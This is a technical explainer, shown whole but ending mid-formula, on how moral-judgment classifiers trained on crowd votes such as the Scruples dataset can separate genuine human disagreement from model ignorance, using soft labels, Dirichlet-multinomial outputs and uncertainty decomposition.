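# Telling moral disagreement from model ignorance in norm classifiers

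## What a norm classifier predicts and the two reasons it can be unsure

A norm classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a description of an action or situation and predicts how people judge it morally. For "reading my roommate's diary" it might return 0.9 for "wrong" and 0.1 for "not wrong". Researchers build one by collecting descriptions, asking people for verdicts and fitting a language model to the answers. Delphi, one of the larger examples, learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, all from existing crowdsourced datasets, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021).

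One use of such a model is to guide an agent, a program that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Training usually rewards the agent for reaching the goal, and the reward can leave out everything else. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked the morally significant actions in the source code of 25 text adventure games. Of the actions that earned points in expert players' walkthroughs, 17.2% were immoral. Their remedy was an "artificial conscience", a classifier of moral judgments that scores the actions open to the agent. The agent then chooses based on both that score and the expected reward.

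The score can carry a lot of weight. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used close relatives of norm classifiers, which flag attributes such as deception or stealing. They took agents that had already learned to win text games and mixed the classifiers' scores into each choice at the moment of acting:

P(action) = (1 − α) · P_agent(action) + α · P_classifier(action)

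With α at 0.5, ethical violations fell from 162% of a randomly acting agent's total to about 100%, and game points fell from 29.7 to 15.6. An agent's conduct and success can therefore depend on whether a classifier outputs 0.4 or 0.6, so it matters what those outputs mean. These classifiers had little chance to learn which cases people disagree about, because Mujtaba and colleagues removed the training examples on which crowdworkers had reached no consensus.

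### The Scruples votes

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) preserved disagreement between voters in their dataset, *SCRUPLES*, first released in 2020. The data come from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe something they did or are thinking of doing and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users vote by writing one of five abbreviations in a comment. The dataset contains 32,766 anecdotes with 626,714 judgments, taken from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. The table gives the five verdicts, how often voters used each one in the 2,500 anecdotes of the development set (the part of the data reserved for tuning models), and the votes on two real posts.

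| Abbreviation | Who is in the wrong | Share of all votes | Votes: silence about an affair | Votes: towing a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | the author | 29.8% | 7 | 0 |
| NTA | someone else | 54.4% | 8 | 14 |
| ESH | everybody | 4.8% | 0 | 0 |
| NAH | nobody | 8.9% | 0 | 0 |
| INFO | (more information needed) | 2.1% | 0 | 1 |

In the first post, the author had kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. The author considered it none of their business but had begun to feel bad for the wife because she looked so happy. Seven voters blamed the author and eight blamed someone else. In the second post, the author wanted to have a car towed from a building with too little parking. The author had already told the driver, who did not live there, to keep out. The voters on this post almost all agreed.

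Each described situation that people vote on is a *case*. The fraction of people who give it a particular verdict is that verdict's *vote share*, and the shares over all verdicts make up the *vote distribution*. We want to know the true distribution, the one that would emerge if the whole community voted, but the recorded votes are only a sample from it. The median anecdote has eight votes, and the mean is about nineteen because a few posts drew very large numbers of comments. A sample of eight can differ considerably from the community by chance. If exactly half of a community condemned some act, eight voters drawn at random would still divide 6–2 or more lopsidedly 29% of the time. Extraction adds a little noise too, because Lourie and colleagues read the verdicts out of comments with text-matching rules that were accurate but not perfect.

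Scruples has a second, simpler part, the Dilemmas, which contains 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from the anecdotes. Crowdworkers picked the less ethical action in each pair. Each pair has five votes, except those in the development and test sets, which have ten. In one pair, all five voters thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to quiet their toddler in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Voters split 2–3 on another pair, which compared being hurt by a friend's abortion with making a roommate pay for shared food.

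In both parts the thing to predict is what people judge, which may or may not be what is right. Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgments people actually make, and leave it to prescriptive ethics to ask which judgments are correct. They also warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate in another. A norm classifier could forecast every vote on r/AmItheAsshole perfectly and the forum could still be mistaken about tipping, or about adultery. When such a model is uncertain, then, it is uncertain about a fact of opinion, much as a pollster is. (Whether each vote expresses a moral opinion in the first place is a separate worry.)

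### Turning votes into a training target

A model that learns from votes can be trained on *hard labels*, which keep only the majority verdict, or *soft labels*, which keep the vote shares. For the post about the affair, the soft label is 47% for the author and 53% for someone else. The hard label is "someone else is wrong", which a single changed vote would have reversed. Predicting soft labels has become a standard task for contested questions of many kinds. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a research competition about learning from disagreement, lists it as one of two tasks, along with predicting how each annotator would vote.

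Training then adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. The standard choice is *cross-entropy*, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the verdicts people gave. With p for the vote shares in the label and q for the model's predicted probabilities, the loss on one case is

loss = −Σ p(verdict) · ln q(verdict)

If 60% of voters call a case wrong and 40% call it not wrong, a soft label records that split. Against this label, a 60/40 prediction has a cross-entropy loss of 0.67, and an overconfident 90/10 prediction has a loss of 0.98. With the hard label "wrong", the losses are 0.51 for 60/40 and 0.11 for 90/10. Training on the hard label therefore pushes the model towards certainty on a case where voters disagree.

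Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67 under the soft label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) explains why by splitting the loss into two parts, the spread in the votes and the distance between the model's prediction and the votes. Training can shrink only the distance. A high loss on a case therefore doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because people's votes on that case may be split.

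### What an output of 0.5 can mean

Lourie and colleagues point out that when a classifier outputs 0.5 for "the author is wrong", this could mean either a 100% chance that half of people choose that verdict or a 50% chance that everyone does. The softmax, the usual last layer of a neural network, produces only one probability per verdict, so its output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

This ambiguity predates norm classifiers. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate it with a coin. If the coin is certainly fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If nothing is known about its bias, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average probability of heads is also 1/2. That average gives the right odds for the next toss, but it doesn't show whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is unknown.

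*Disagreement* is the spread in people's verdicts on a case that would remain even if the true vote shares were known. *Ignorance* is the model's uncertainty about those shares. *Total uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the next person's verdict that results from both. Researchers mostly call disagreement "aleatoric" uncertainty and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty, but usage varies. Singh and colleagues, for example, apply "epistemic" to data on which annotators are divided, which reverses the common convention.

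The quantities can be measured with entropy, a standard gauge of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a choice between two verdicts it runs from 0 bits, when the verdict is certain, to 1 bit at even odds. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, who study how people label emotions in text, give the usual recipe. Start from several candidate vote distributions, each a possible answer to how people would vote. The entropy of their average is total uncertainty. The average of their entropies is the estimate of disagreement. Subtract the second from the first and what remains is ignorance. Applied to three models that all put out 0.5, the recipe gives these values in bits:

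| What the model has to go on | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly half of people condemn the act | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone condemns it or nobody does, at even odds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% condemn it or 80% do, at even odds | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

A single vote would remove all the uncertainty in the second row but give the first model no new information. In this sense, ignorance is reducible and disagreement is not. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses the same sum for language models that stand in for a pool of human experts. A model that correctly predicts an evenly split pool has made no mistake. As Lail puts it, "disagreement is not error". But its total uncertainty is as high as that of a model that has no idea how the pool would vote, so ranking cases by total uncertainty mixes up disagreement and ignorance.

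Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that the two kinds of uncertainty are relative to the information the model receives, and that adding information can turn one into the other. In the towed car example, the title asks only about having someone's car towed. Many different stories fit that title, and their readers would presumably vote differently, so some spread would remain however well the model knew the average vote for it. Adding the text, which mentions an earlier warning to the driver, nearly eliminates the spread, but it also gives the model a longer description to understand and more ways to misjudge it.

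### Too few examples, or cases that look alike

Ignorance has at least two sources, and more data affects them differently. The better-known one is a shortage of training examples. A model that has seen four anecdotes about surrogacy contracts has little basis for predicting votes on a fifth. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this approximation uncertainty, the gap between the predictor that training produced and the best one this type of model could reach. It shrinks as examples are added, and it should be largest on an *unfamiliar case*, one unlike those in the training data.

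The other reason a classifier can be unsure is that it cannot tell apart cases that people judge differently. This is harder to notice because the model can still be well *calibrated*, meaning that among cases given the same prediction, the predicted probability matches the observed frequency on average. If a model gives 0.7 for "wrong" to 200 cases with ten votes each, it is calibrated at that value when about 1,400 of the 2,000 votes are for "wrong", even if 0.7 is not right for any single case. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) also illustrates this with coins: a calibrated forecaster may give 50% for heads because the coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

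A moral version would be a thousand anecdotes about driving off in a roommate's car, half of which mention near the end that the roommate had said yes. Voters read to the end and condemn 5% of the drivers who had permission and 95% of those who did not. A model that fails to pick up the sentence about permission outputs 0.5 for every anecdote. It is perfectly calibrated but 45 percentage points off on each one. Training it on another ten thousand such anecdotes will only make it more confident in 0.5, unless they also help it pick up the sentence. Johnson and colleagues call the error from lumping such cases together "grouping loss". There is some reason to expect it in Scruples, since Lourie and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty of the anecdotes lies in following complicated stories, more than in learning basic moral judgments.

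It is less clear how much this second source matters for large neural networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reasoned that such networks are flexible enough to represent almost any pattern, so uncertainty about having chosen the wrong type of model mostly disappears. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) substantially qualify this view. They argue that even a flexible network can be systematically wrong, because finite data and training constraints keep it from learning the pattern, and that the usual estimates count this error as aleatoric uncertainty. In one of their synthetic tests, part of the data had almost no randomness but followed a curve that was hard to learn. An ensemble (several networks trained separately, with their predictions combined) missed the curve there, and its estimates showed high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. The test involved predicting numbers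 rather than verdicts, but the borrowed car case is closely parallel, since a model that overlooks the permission would confidently predict an evenly divided community.

The source of a classifier's uncertainty matters when an agent can wait, gather more information, or *defer*, which means handing the decision to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source may be irrelevant when the agent is forced to decide. A person might know what the community thinks about borrowed cars, but it is less obvious what a person adds when the community is known to be split 7–8. Two questions remain. Can training make a norm classifier separate disagreement from ignorance? And should an agent that relies on the classifier defer only when the model is ignorant, or also when people disagree?

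## The view that predicting vote shares is enough

Suppose a norm classifier predicts that 60% of people will condemn an act, and 60% do. On the view that predicting vote shares is enough, the model has dealt with the disagreement, and researchers need no special method for it. They should train on soft labels, which keep the vote shares, and reduce the remaining errors with more data and better models. Good evidence supports this view, and its main weakness appears only when the model predicts the shares badly.

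### The case against majority labels

The view began as a complaint about how researchers build datasets. They usually collect several judgments of each item, keep the majority answer and treat the rest as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argued that this is reasonable for deciding whether a picture contains a bird, but not whether a comment is toxic, because questions like the second can have several plausible answers and a majority label hides that. Some researchers, such as Mujtaba and colleagues, instead discard the items on which people disagree, but Plank notes that this wastes data and can make the model worse. Plank also concedes that some variation is error, such as a lapse of attention, and that separating error from real variation remains a challenge.

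In an influential early experiment, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments of 10,000 low-resolution photographs, about 51 per image, with ten possible answers such as cat, dog and truck. They reasoned that a model should predict the next person's answer, and that the majority label is the ideal target only if everyone would give it. They trained eight kinds of neural network on hard labels (one answer per image) and on soft labels (the share of people who gave each answer). On the test images least like the training images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4% and lowered cross-entropy from 2.9 to 1.8. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

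Peterson and colleagues also tried giving every image in a category the same soft label, so that every cat was labeled, say, slightly dog-like. Networks trained this way matched people's judgments less well than networks trained on separate labels for each image, so the latter had learned something about which images confuse people. A norm classifier needs the same ability, because knowing that moral questions are often divisive isn't much use without knowing which ones are.

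The mathematics also favours soft labels. In symbols, the two parts of the cross-entropy loss, the spread in the votes p and the distance of the prediction q from them, are

loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the votes, and D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's prediction q is from the vote shares p. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model outputs the vote shares. If the model predicts 90/10 and the vote is 60/40, the divergence is 0.31.

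Singh and colleagues found that training on soft labels reduced the divergence on all three datasets they tested. It fell from 0.60 to 0.41 on difficult photographs, from 0.43 to 0.36 on ratings of politeness, and from 0.37 to 0.32 on ChaosNLI, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. They give the average reduction as 32%, but these figures average about 20%, and only the photographs reach 32%. Soft labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the datasets, and they raised it on ChaosNLI. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for emotions in text, where soft labels gave a much better fit to the annotators' judgments and did almost as well at picking single labels.

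Singh and colleagues also checked whether the model was most uncertain where people were most divided. On ChaosNLI, soft labels raised the correlation between the entropy of the prediction and the entropy of the votes, but only from 0.13 to 0.28. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so sparse votes can hardly explain why the correlation stayed so low. Part of the reason may be that Singh and colleagues trained only a small network on top of a fixed language model. Still, the correlation is far too weak for the model's uncertainty to stand in for human disagreement.

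The benefit also depends on the data. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods across language and image tasks. Where each item had many judgments from reliable annotators, training on soft labels worked better than training on majority labels or gold labels (the reference answers). Elsewhere, combining gold and soft labels was generally best for predicting the reference answer. The Scruples anecdotes have no gold labels and a median of eight votes each, from whichever forum users commented.

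### Checking a model against the votes

A researcher who trains a classifier on vote shares has to evaluate it on them too. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual calibration test can penalize an oracle, a classifier that outputs the exact vote shares. If 60% of people choose the majority answer on every item, the oracle gives that answer a probability of 0.6. The test counts the majority answer as correct, so the oracle is scored as right 100% of the time and looks badly underconfident. On part of ChaosNLI, the oracle's calibration error was 0.25, while an ordinary language model did better, at 0.14.

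Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the prediction with the votes on each case. One of their measures is the total variation distance, which for two verdicts is the gap between the predicted and actual share. They also applied temperature scaling to the ordinary model. This common correction makes all of a model's predictions more or less extreme by the same factor. The usual calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. A model can therefore have a low calibration error and still be far off on individual cases.

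*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* also scored predictions against the votes on each item. Fifteen teams entered the competition, which used four datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference, but none on moral judgments. It dropped cross-entropy, citing earlier work on the metric's counterintuitive properties, and scored entries by their distance from the vote shares.

In the irony task, annotators decided whether a reply was ironic. The best entry had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, against 0.518 for a baseline that always predicted the most frequent vote distribution in the training data. This distance counts each miss twice, once for "ironic" and once for "not ironic", so the best entry was off by about 21 percentage points on average and the baseline by 26. Some error is unavoidable because the items had only about five votes each. If a population is evenly split, the split among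 five random voters will differ from the true 50% by 19 points on average, so even a model that predicted the population's split perfectly would appear to miss by that much.

The three best entries overall predicted how each annotator would vote and then added up the votes, rather than predicting the shares directly. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed entry, which showed a large language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers. The team also considered training directly on label distributions promising. Predicting individual votes may be harder in a moral community. Every annotator in the competition's test data had also appeared in the training data, but many of the next voters on a forum like r/AmItheAsshole will not have.

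Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models that state their confidence as a number. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, they rewarded a model for stating a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose its answer, which reduced overconfidence on contested items. But a stated confidence of 0.5, like a softmax output of 0.5, could mean either that annotators disagree or that the model doesn't know the answer.

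### Four training targets on Scruples

Lourie and colleagues compared soft labels with the alternatives on moral judgments. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time, in four ways:

- Majority training used hard labels.
- Soft training used the vote shares.
- Count training treated each vote as a separate example, so a post with a thousand votes mattered a hundred times as much as a post with ten.
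- Dirichlet training used the vote counts and a different last layer, which outputs a distribution over possible vote shares.

The table shows their results on the development sets. The first number is the cross-entropy against the vote shares (lower is better). The number in brackets is the F1 score, which measures how well the model picks the top verdict (higher is better).

| Training | Anecdotes, BERT | Anecdotes, RoBERTa | Paired actions, BERT | Paired actions, RoBERTa |
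|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.081 (0.218) | 1.043 (0.278) | 0.604 (0.728) | 0.578 (0.757) |
| Soft | 1.053 (0.212) | 1.027 (0.346) | 0.594 (0.725) | 0.570 (0.764) |
| Counts | 1.074 (0.235) | 1.045 (0.239) | 0.598 (0.728) | 0.570 (0.763) |
| Dirichlet | 1.059 (0.232) | 1.027 (0.296) | 0.595 (0.729) | 0.570 (0.760) |

These results are from 2020, and today's language models are far more capable. Training on soft labels gave a lower cross-entropy than training on majority labels in all four columns. With RoBERTa on the anecdotes, it also raised the F1 score from 0.278 to 0.346, so the minority votes helped the model predict the majority verdict. Training on vote counts did no better there than training on majority labels. Lourie and colleagues suspect that a few anecdotes with thousands more votes than the others dominated the training.

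The improvement on the anecdotes, from 1.043 to 1.027, is small. The paired actions offer a rough check on how much scores vary by chance. Every training pair has five votes, so soft and count training are equivalent, yet BERT scored 0.594 with one and 0.598 with the other. Differences of a few thousandths may therefore be chance variation in training, but the 0.016 improvement on the anecdotes is larger than that. Lourie and colleagues had also applied temperature scaling to every model before scoring it, which would already have removed some of the overconfidence that majority labels cause.

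Dirichlet training tied with soft training for RoBERTa. If the aim is only to predict vote shares, these results give no reason to prefer Dirichlet training, the more elaborate method.

### Why 0.5 remains ambiguous

Soft labels lead to the right output when the model can tell cases apart. Suppose instead that it cannot distinguish n cases, perhaps because it misses the sentence in which a roommate gives permission to borrow a car. It has to give all of them the same probability q of "wrong". If pᵢ is the share of voters who condemn case i, the average loss is

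−(1/n) Σ [pᵢ ln q + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − q)] = −[p̄ ln q + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − q)]

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, meaning that each share is only multiplied by a number and added up, so the individual shares disappear and only their average affects the loss. The best output is q = p̄.

Now take two sets of 100 cases with ten votes each. In the first set, voters split 5–5 on every case. In the second, they condemn 50 of the cases unanimously and approve of the other 50 unanimously. If the model cannot tell the cases within a set apart, its best output is 0.5 for both sets:

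| Votes | Best output | Loss | Average entropy of the votes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases at 5–5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 50 cases at 10–0 and 50 at 0–10 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The two sets have the same loss at every value of q, not only at 0.5, so a better optimiser would not help.

Training on one randomly chosen vote per case has the same limit. If a case has vote shares p and the model predicts shares q, the expected loss on a random vote is −Σ p ln q, which is the soft-label loss. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove this in *Same Target, Different Basins* and test it on the photographs that Peterson and colleagues collected. With about 50 votes per image, soft labels gave a loss of 0.510 and drawing a new vote in each pass through the data gave 0.505, compared with 0.728 for majority labels.

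With only five votes per image, drawing votes did somewhat better than soft labels, at 0.560 against 0.586. The advantage was larger on images where the few recorded votes were further from the full set. This might matter for Scruples, where votes are also scarce, though a test on photographs is only weak evidence about moral anecdotes. Drawing votes affects how well the model learns the shares, but it doesn't make the meaning of 0.5 any clearer.

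Training on the Manhattan distance, as one team in the LeWiDi competition did to match the scoring, doesn't help either. The median share minimises the average distance. If voters unanimously condemn 60 cases and unanimously approve of 40, and the model can't tell the cases apart, its best output under this loss is 1, which doesn't reflect the 40 approved cases at all. Under cross-entropy, the model would at least output 0.6.

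### Measuring ignorance over a whole dataset

Someone who has the votes can tell the two sets apart, as the last column of the table shows. Subtracting the votes' average entropy from the model's average loss gives the average divergence between the votes and the predictions, by the formula for a single case. If the model's outputs are calibrated, this is its average ignorance. In the first set it is 0, because the model's 0.5 is correct for every case. In the second it is 0.693 (1 bit), because the predictions give no information about which way the voters went. If the outputs are miscalibrated, the difference also includes that error.

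Researchers should do this subtraction on cases held out of training, because a model can memorise the votes on its training cases. They also need enough votes per case, because small samples tend to look more lopsided than the population they come from, which makes their entropy too low. If a community is evenly split on every case and each case has eight votes, the average entropy of the recorded votes is about 0.626 instead of 0.693. A model that correctly outputs 0.5 would then seem to have 0.067 of ignorance when it has none. With a single vote per case, the recorded entropy is always zero, so the subtraction would count all of the loss as ignorance.

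Lourie and colleagues developed an estimator, BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), that deals with this problem. It estimates the loss of an oracle that knows the true vote shares of each case but not which votes people happened to cast. No model can expect a lower loss than this. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Assume that the true shares vary from case to case according to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about shares, and that each person's vote is a random draw from the true shares of the case.
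2. Find the Dirichlet distribution that best explains the vote counts in the whole dataset.
3. For each case, combine that distribution with the recorded votes to get a range of plausible true shares.
4. Draw shares from that range, score them against the recorded votes as if they were the oracle's predictions, and average over thousands of draws.

For example, suppose the second step found all shares from 0 to 1 equally likely. If all eight voters condemn an act, the third step puts the true share at 90% on average, not 100%, since eight people can agree by chance. The oracle's expected loss on this case is 0.11, whereas the entropy of the recorded votes is 0. In simulations where Lourie and colleagues knew the true answer, the estimated cross-entropy was off by 0.1% for data like the anecdotes and by 1.1% with only three votes per case.

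They compared this floor with the Dirichlet version of RoBERTa, the best model on the test sets. (They give no test scores for the soft version, but the two had tied on the development sets.)

| Test set | Model's loss | BEST estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes | 1.030 | 0.742 | 0.288 |
| Paired actions | 0.566 | 0.498 | 0.068 |

Disagreement accounts for most of the loss in both rows, about 72% for the anecdotes and 88% for the paired actions. This supports the view that much of what looks like error is people disagreeing. The remaining loss is still substantial. For a model that outputs 0.5 on a pair of actions, a divergence of 0.068 corresponds to a true share of about 32% or 68%. The divergence on the anecdotes is four times as large, which fits the suspicion that RoBERTa had trouble following the stories. On the anecdotes' development set, where the BEST estimate was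 0.735, soft labels removed only about 5% of the gap that majority training had left.

The estimate for the anecdotes also depends on two doubtful assumptions. BEST treats votes as independent, but users of r/AmItheAsshole can read other people's comments before writing their own. If early comments sway later ones, recorded votes will be more one-sided than the community's independent opinions. BEST would then underestimate the floor, and some of the apparent ignorance would be herd behaviour that no model could predict from the story. BEST also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to how people vote, but controversial posts may well attract more comments. The simulations did not test either problem. Both assumptions are safer for the paired actions, since crowdworkers judged them and each test pair had ten votes.

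Even a perfect estimate would give only the model's average ignorance over the dataset. Suppose that the model outputs 0.5 for all 200 cases in the two sets of 100 from the earlier example. Its average ignorance is 0.347, but its ignorance is 0 for half of the cases and 0.693 for the other half. A developer can get a more specific estimate by doing the subtraction only for held-out cases on which the model outputs roughly 0.5. That would show whether such outputs usually reflect a divided community or model ignorance, which is useful to know before putting the classifier into an agent. The agent, however, will meet new cases on which nobody has voted, so it can't do the subtraction. To tell whether a particular 0.5 reflects disagreement or ignorance, it needs the model to output a measure of uncertainty about the vote shares.

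## The view that vote counts can teach a model its own uncertainty

For each case, a norm classifier could output predicted vote shares and its uncertainty about them. Lourie and colleagues proposed training it to do both from the votes themselves, by replacing the softmax with a *Dirichlet-multinomial layer*. They concluded that such layers separate the model's uncertainty from "controversiality", their word for disagreement. The idea is sound because several votes on one case contain information that their average omits. But the layer mainly learns how often the model fails to distinguish cases that people judge differently. It learns much less about the uncertainty that comes from having too few training examples, and Lourie and colleagues report no test of whether the model's uncertainty is higher where its predictions are wrong.

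### How the layer works

A softmax turns a network's raw outputs z into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The new layer exponentiates but does not divide:

α_k = exp(z_k) for each verdict k

These positive numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The model's output is now a *second-order prediction*, a probability distribution over possible vote shares instead of a single set of shares. Its mean for verdict k is α_k / S, where S is the sum of all the α's, which is the same value the softmax would have given. S is the *concentration*, which measures how tightly the distribution clusters around its mean.

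If the raw outputs for two verdicts are both 0, the mean is 0.5 and the concentration is 2. If they are both 3, the mean is still 0.5 but the concentration is about 40. A softmax returns 0.5 in both cases, so the difference in concentration is lost.

Training needs vote counts in place of majority labels, and a new loss. Suppose that a case has N votes, of which n_k are for verdict k. Imagine that the true shares come from the predicted Dirichlet and that each person then votes at random according to those shares. Averaging over all possible shares gives the probability of the recorded counts:

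P(n) = [N! / ∏ n_k!] · [Γ(S) / Γ(S + N)] · ∏ [Γ(α_k + n_k) / Γ(α_k)]

The loss is −ln P(n). Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The first bracket does not involve the model's outputs, so it has no effect on training. (Lourie and colleagues print Γ(N) and Γ(n_k) there instead of the factorials. This must be a slip, since Γ(0) is infinite and many verdicts get no votes.)

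The method also applies outside ethics. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) used the same loss to learn from volunteers' answers about the shapes of galaxies, with wider distributions for less confident answers.

### Why one vote is too few

With two verdicts, the formula is easier to follow one vote at a time. Let m be the predicted share for "wrong". If k of the first i voters have condemned the act, the model's probability that the next voter will condemn it too is

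(S·m + k) / (S + i)

The concentration S acts like a number of imaginary earlier votes. With m at 0.5 and S at 2, the first voter has a 50% probability of condemning. If they do, the second voter's probability rises to 67%, because the first vote is evidence about the true share. With S at 1,000, it barely rises above 50%.

For the first vote, k and i are both 0, so S cancels and the probability is m. If every case in the training data had only one vote, every concentration would give the same loss, so training could not determine the concentration.

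With five votes, the concentration matters a lot. The table gives the probability of each kind of result when the predicted share is 0.5. The last two columns split the model's total uncertainty of 1 bit into disagreement and ignorance, using the entropy method from the opening section.

| Concentration | 5–0 either way | 4–1 either way | 3–2 either way | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
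| Very high | 6.25% | 31.25% | 62.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12.6% | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 5.6% | 3.8% | 0.11 | 0.89 |

When the concentration is close to 0, a unanimous vote is nearly certain, but the model can't predict which way it will go. A single 5–0 vote is weak evidence about the concentration, but if a third of the cases for which the model predicts 0.5 turn out unanimous, a concentration near 2 fits the votes far better than a very high one. Training on soft labels can't teach the model the concentration, because the loss depends only on the mean.

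The formula also limits the influence of very popular posts. At a concentration of 2, the probability of the thousandth vote depends almost entirely on the earlier 999 votes and very little on the model's prediction. This may be why Dirichlet training did better than count training with RoBERTa on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues still suspect that posts with many votes weigh too heavily in Dirichlet training.

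### What the concentration measures

The model from the earlier example predicts 0.5 both for 100 cases with 5–5 votes and for 100 cases with unanimous votes, half in each direction, because it can't tell the cases within a set apart. Under the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, the best concentration is unlimited for the 5–5 votes and as close to 0 as possible for the unanimous votes. The model still can't predict which acts people condemn, but a low concentration can now indicate its ignorance.

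The same goes for the anecdotes about driving off in a roommate's car, where the model doesn't use the sentence about permission and the true shares are either 5% or 95%. A Dirichlet with that mean and spread has a concentration of about 0.23. The concentration would stay low with more such anecdotes, so the layer can detect the kind of ignorance that more data does not remove.

Training on vote counts is much worse at teaching a model to recognize its own ignorance. Suppose the training data contain four anecdotes about surrogacy contracts, and voters happened to divide 5–5 on each. The loss on these four is lowest at unlimited concentration, even though four cases are weak evidence about a fifth. The formula doesn't account for how many similar cases the model has seen.

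A related problem arises if the network memorises its training cases. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which ten votes divide 1–2–7 over three answers. The Dirichlet parameters (1, 2, 7) and (10, 20, 70) both predict these shares exactly, but the loss is 2.89 for the first set and 2.23 for the second. Once the mean matches the recorded vote shares, more confidence always lowers the loss. A network that has memorised the votes will therefore assign very high confidence to its predictions on every training case, and may do the same on new ones. The best Dirichlet versions of RoBERTa were trained for only two passes through the anecdotes and seven through the paired actions, which leaves limited room for memorising.

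Like BEST, the loss assumes that people vote independently. If forum users copy each other, the best-fitting concentration falls for reasons unrelated to model ignorance. The effect may be modest, because Lourie and colleagues kept only direct replies to the post, and the site shows other people's comments below the response form.

### What the impossibility results rule out

The Dirichlet-multinomial layer is a form of *evidential deep learning*, in which a single network outputs a distribution over probabilities. Most evidential methods learn from one label per example. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that the usual losses do not reward such a network for representing its ignorance faithfully.

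Many of the losses compute the ordinary loss for each possible set of shares, then average the results, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each set. If a model has no information and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average cross-entropy loss is 1. If it instead assigned all its probability to a share of 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. By Jensen's inequality, spreading the distribution out around the same mean never lowers the average of a convex loss. Bengs and colleagues apply this to a coin. If 70% of the tosses so far were heads, the best prediction under such a loss is complete certainty in a 70% chance of heads, whether there were ten tosses or ten million.

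Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for departing from a flat distribution, multiplied by a weight λ that they choose. Bengs and colleagues proved that the model's output still indicates certainty if λ is too small, and indicates uncertainty even with unlimited data if λ is too large. They also simulated ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best prediction, on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). The result depended mostly on λ, rising from 0 with λ at 0.00001 to 7.4 at 0.1 and 9.96 at 10.

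A different loss might conceivably have done better. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argued that none will, and proved it for losses that meet certain conditions. The core of the matter takes only a few lines. Let Q be what the model really believes about the vote shares, R what it reports, and p̄ the average share of each verdict under Q. If one vote then arrives, the loss that the model should expect is

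expected loss = Σ p̄(verdict) · L(R, verdict)

The expected loss on a single vote depends on Q only through its mean. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to an evenly divided community, while another assigns half to unanimous condemnation and half to unanimous approval. Both have a mean of 0.5, so any given report has the same expected loss under either model, and a report that is best for one is also best for the other. No loss on single votes can therefore make honest reporting the uniquely best policy for both.

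This argument stops working at the second vote. The probability that two voters both condemn an act is the average of the squared share, which for a Dirichlet equals

m² + m(1 − m) / (S + 1)

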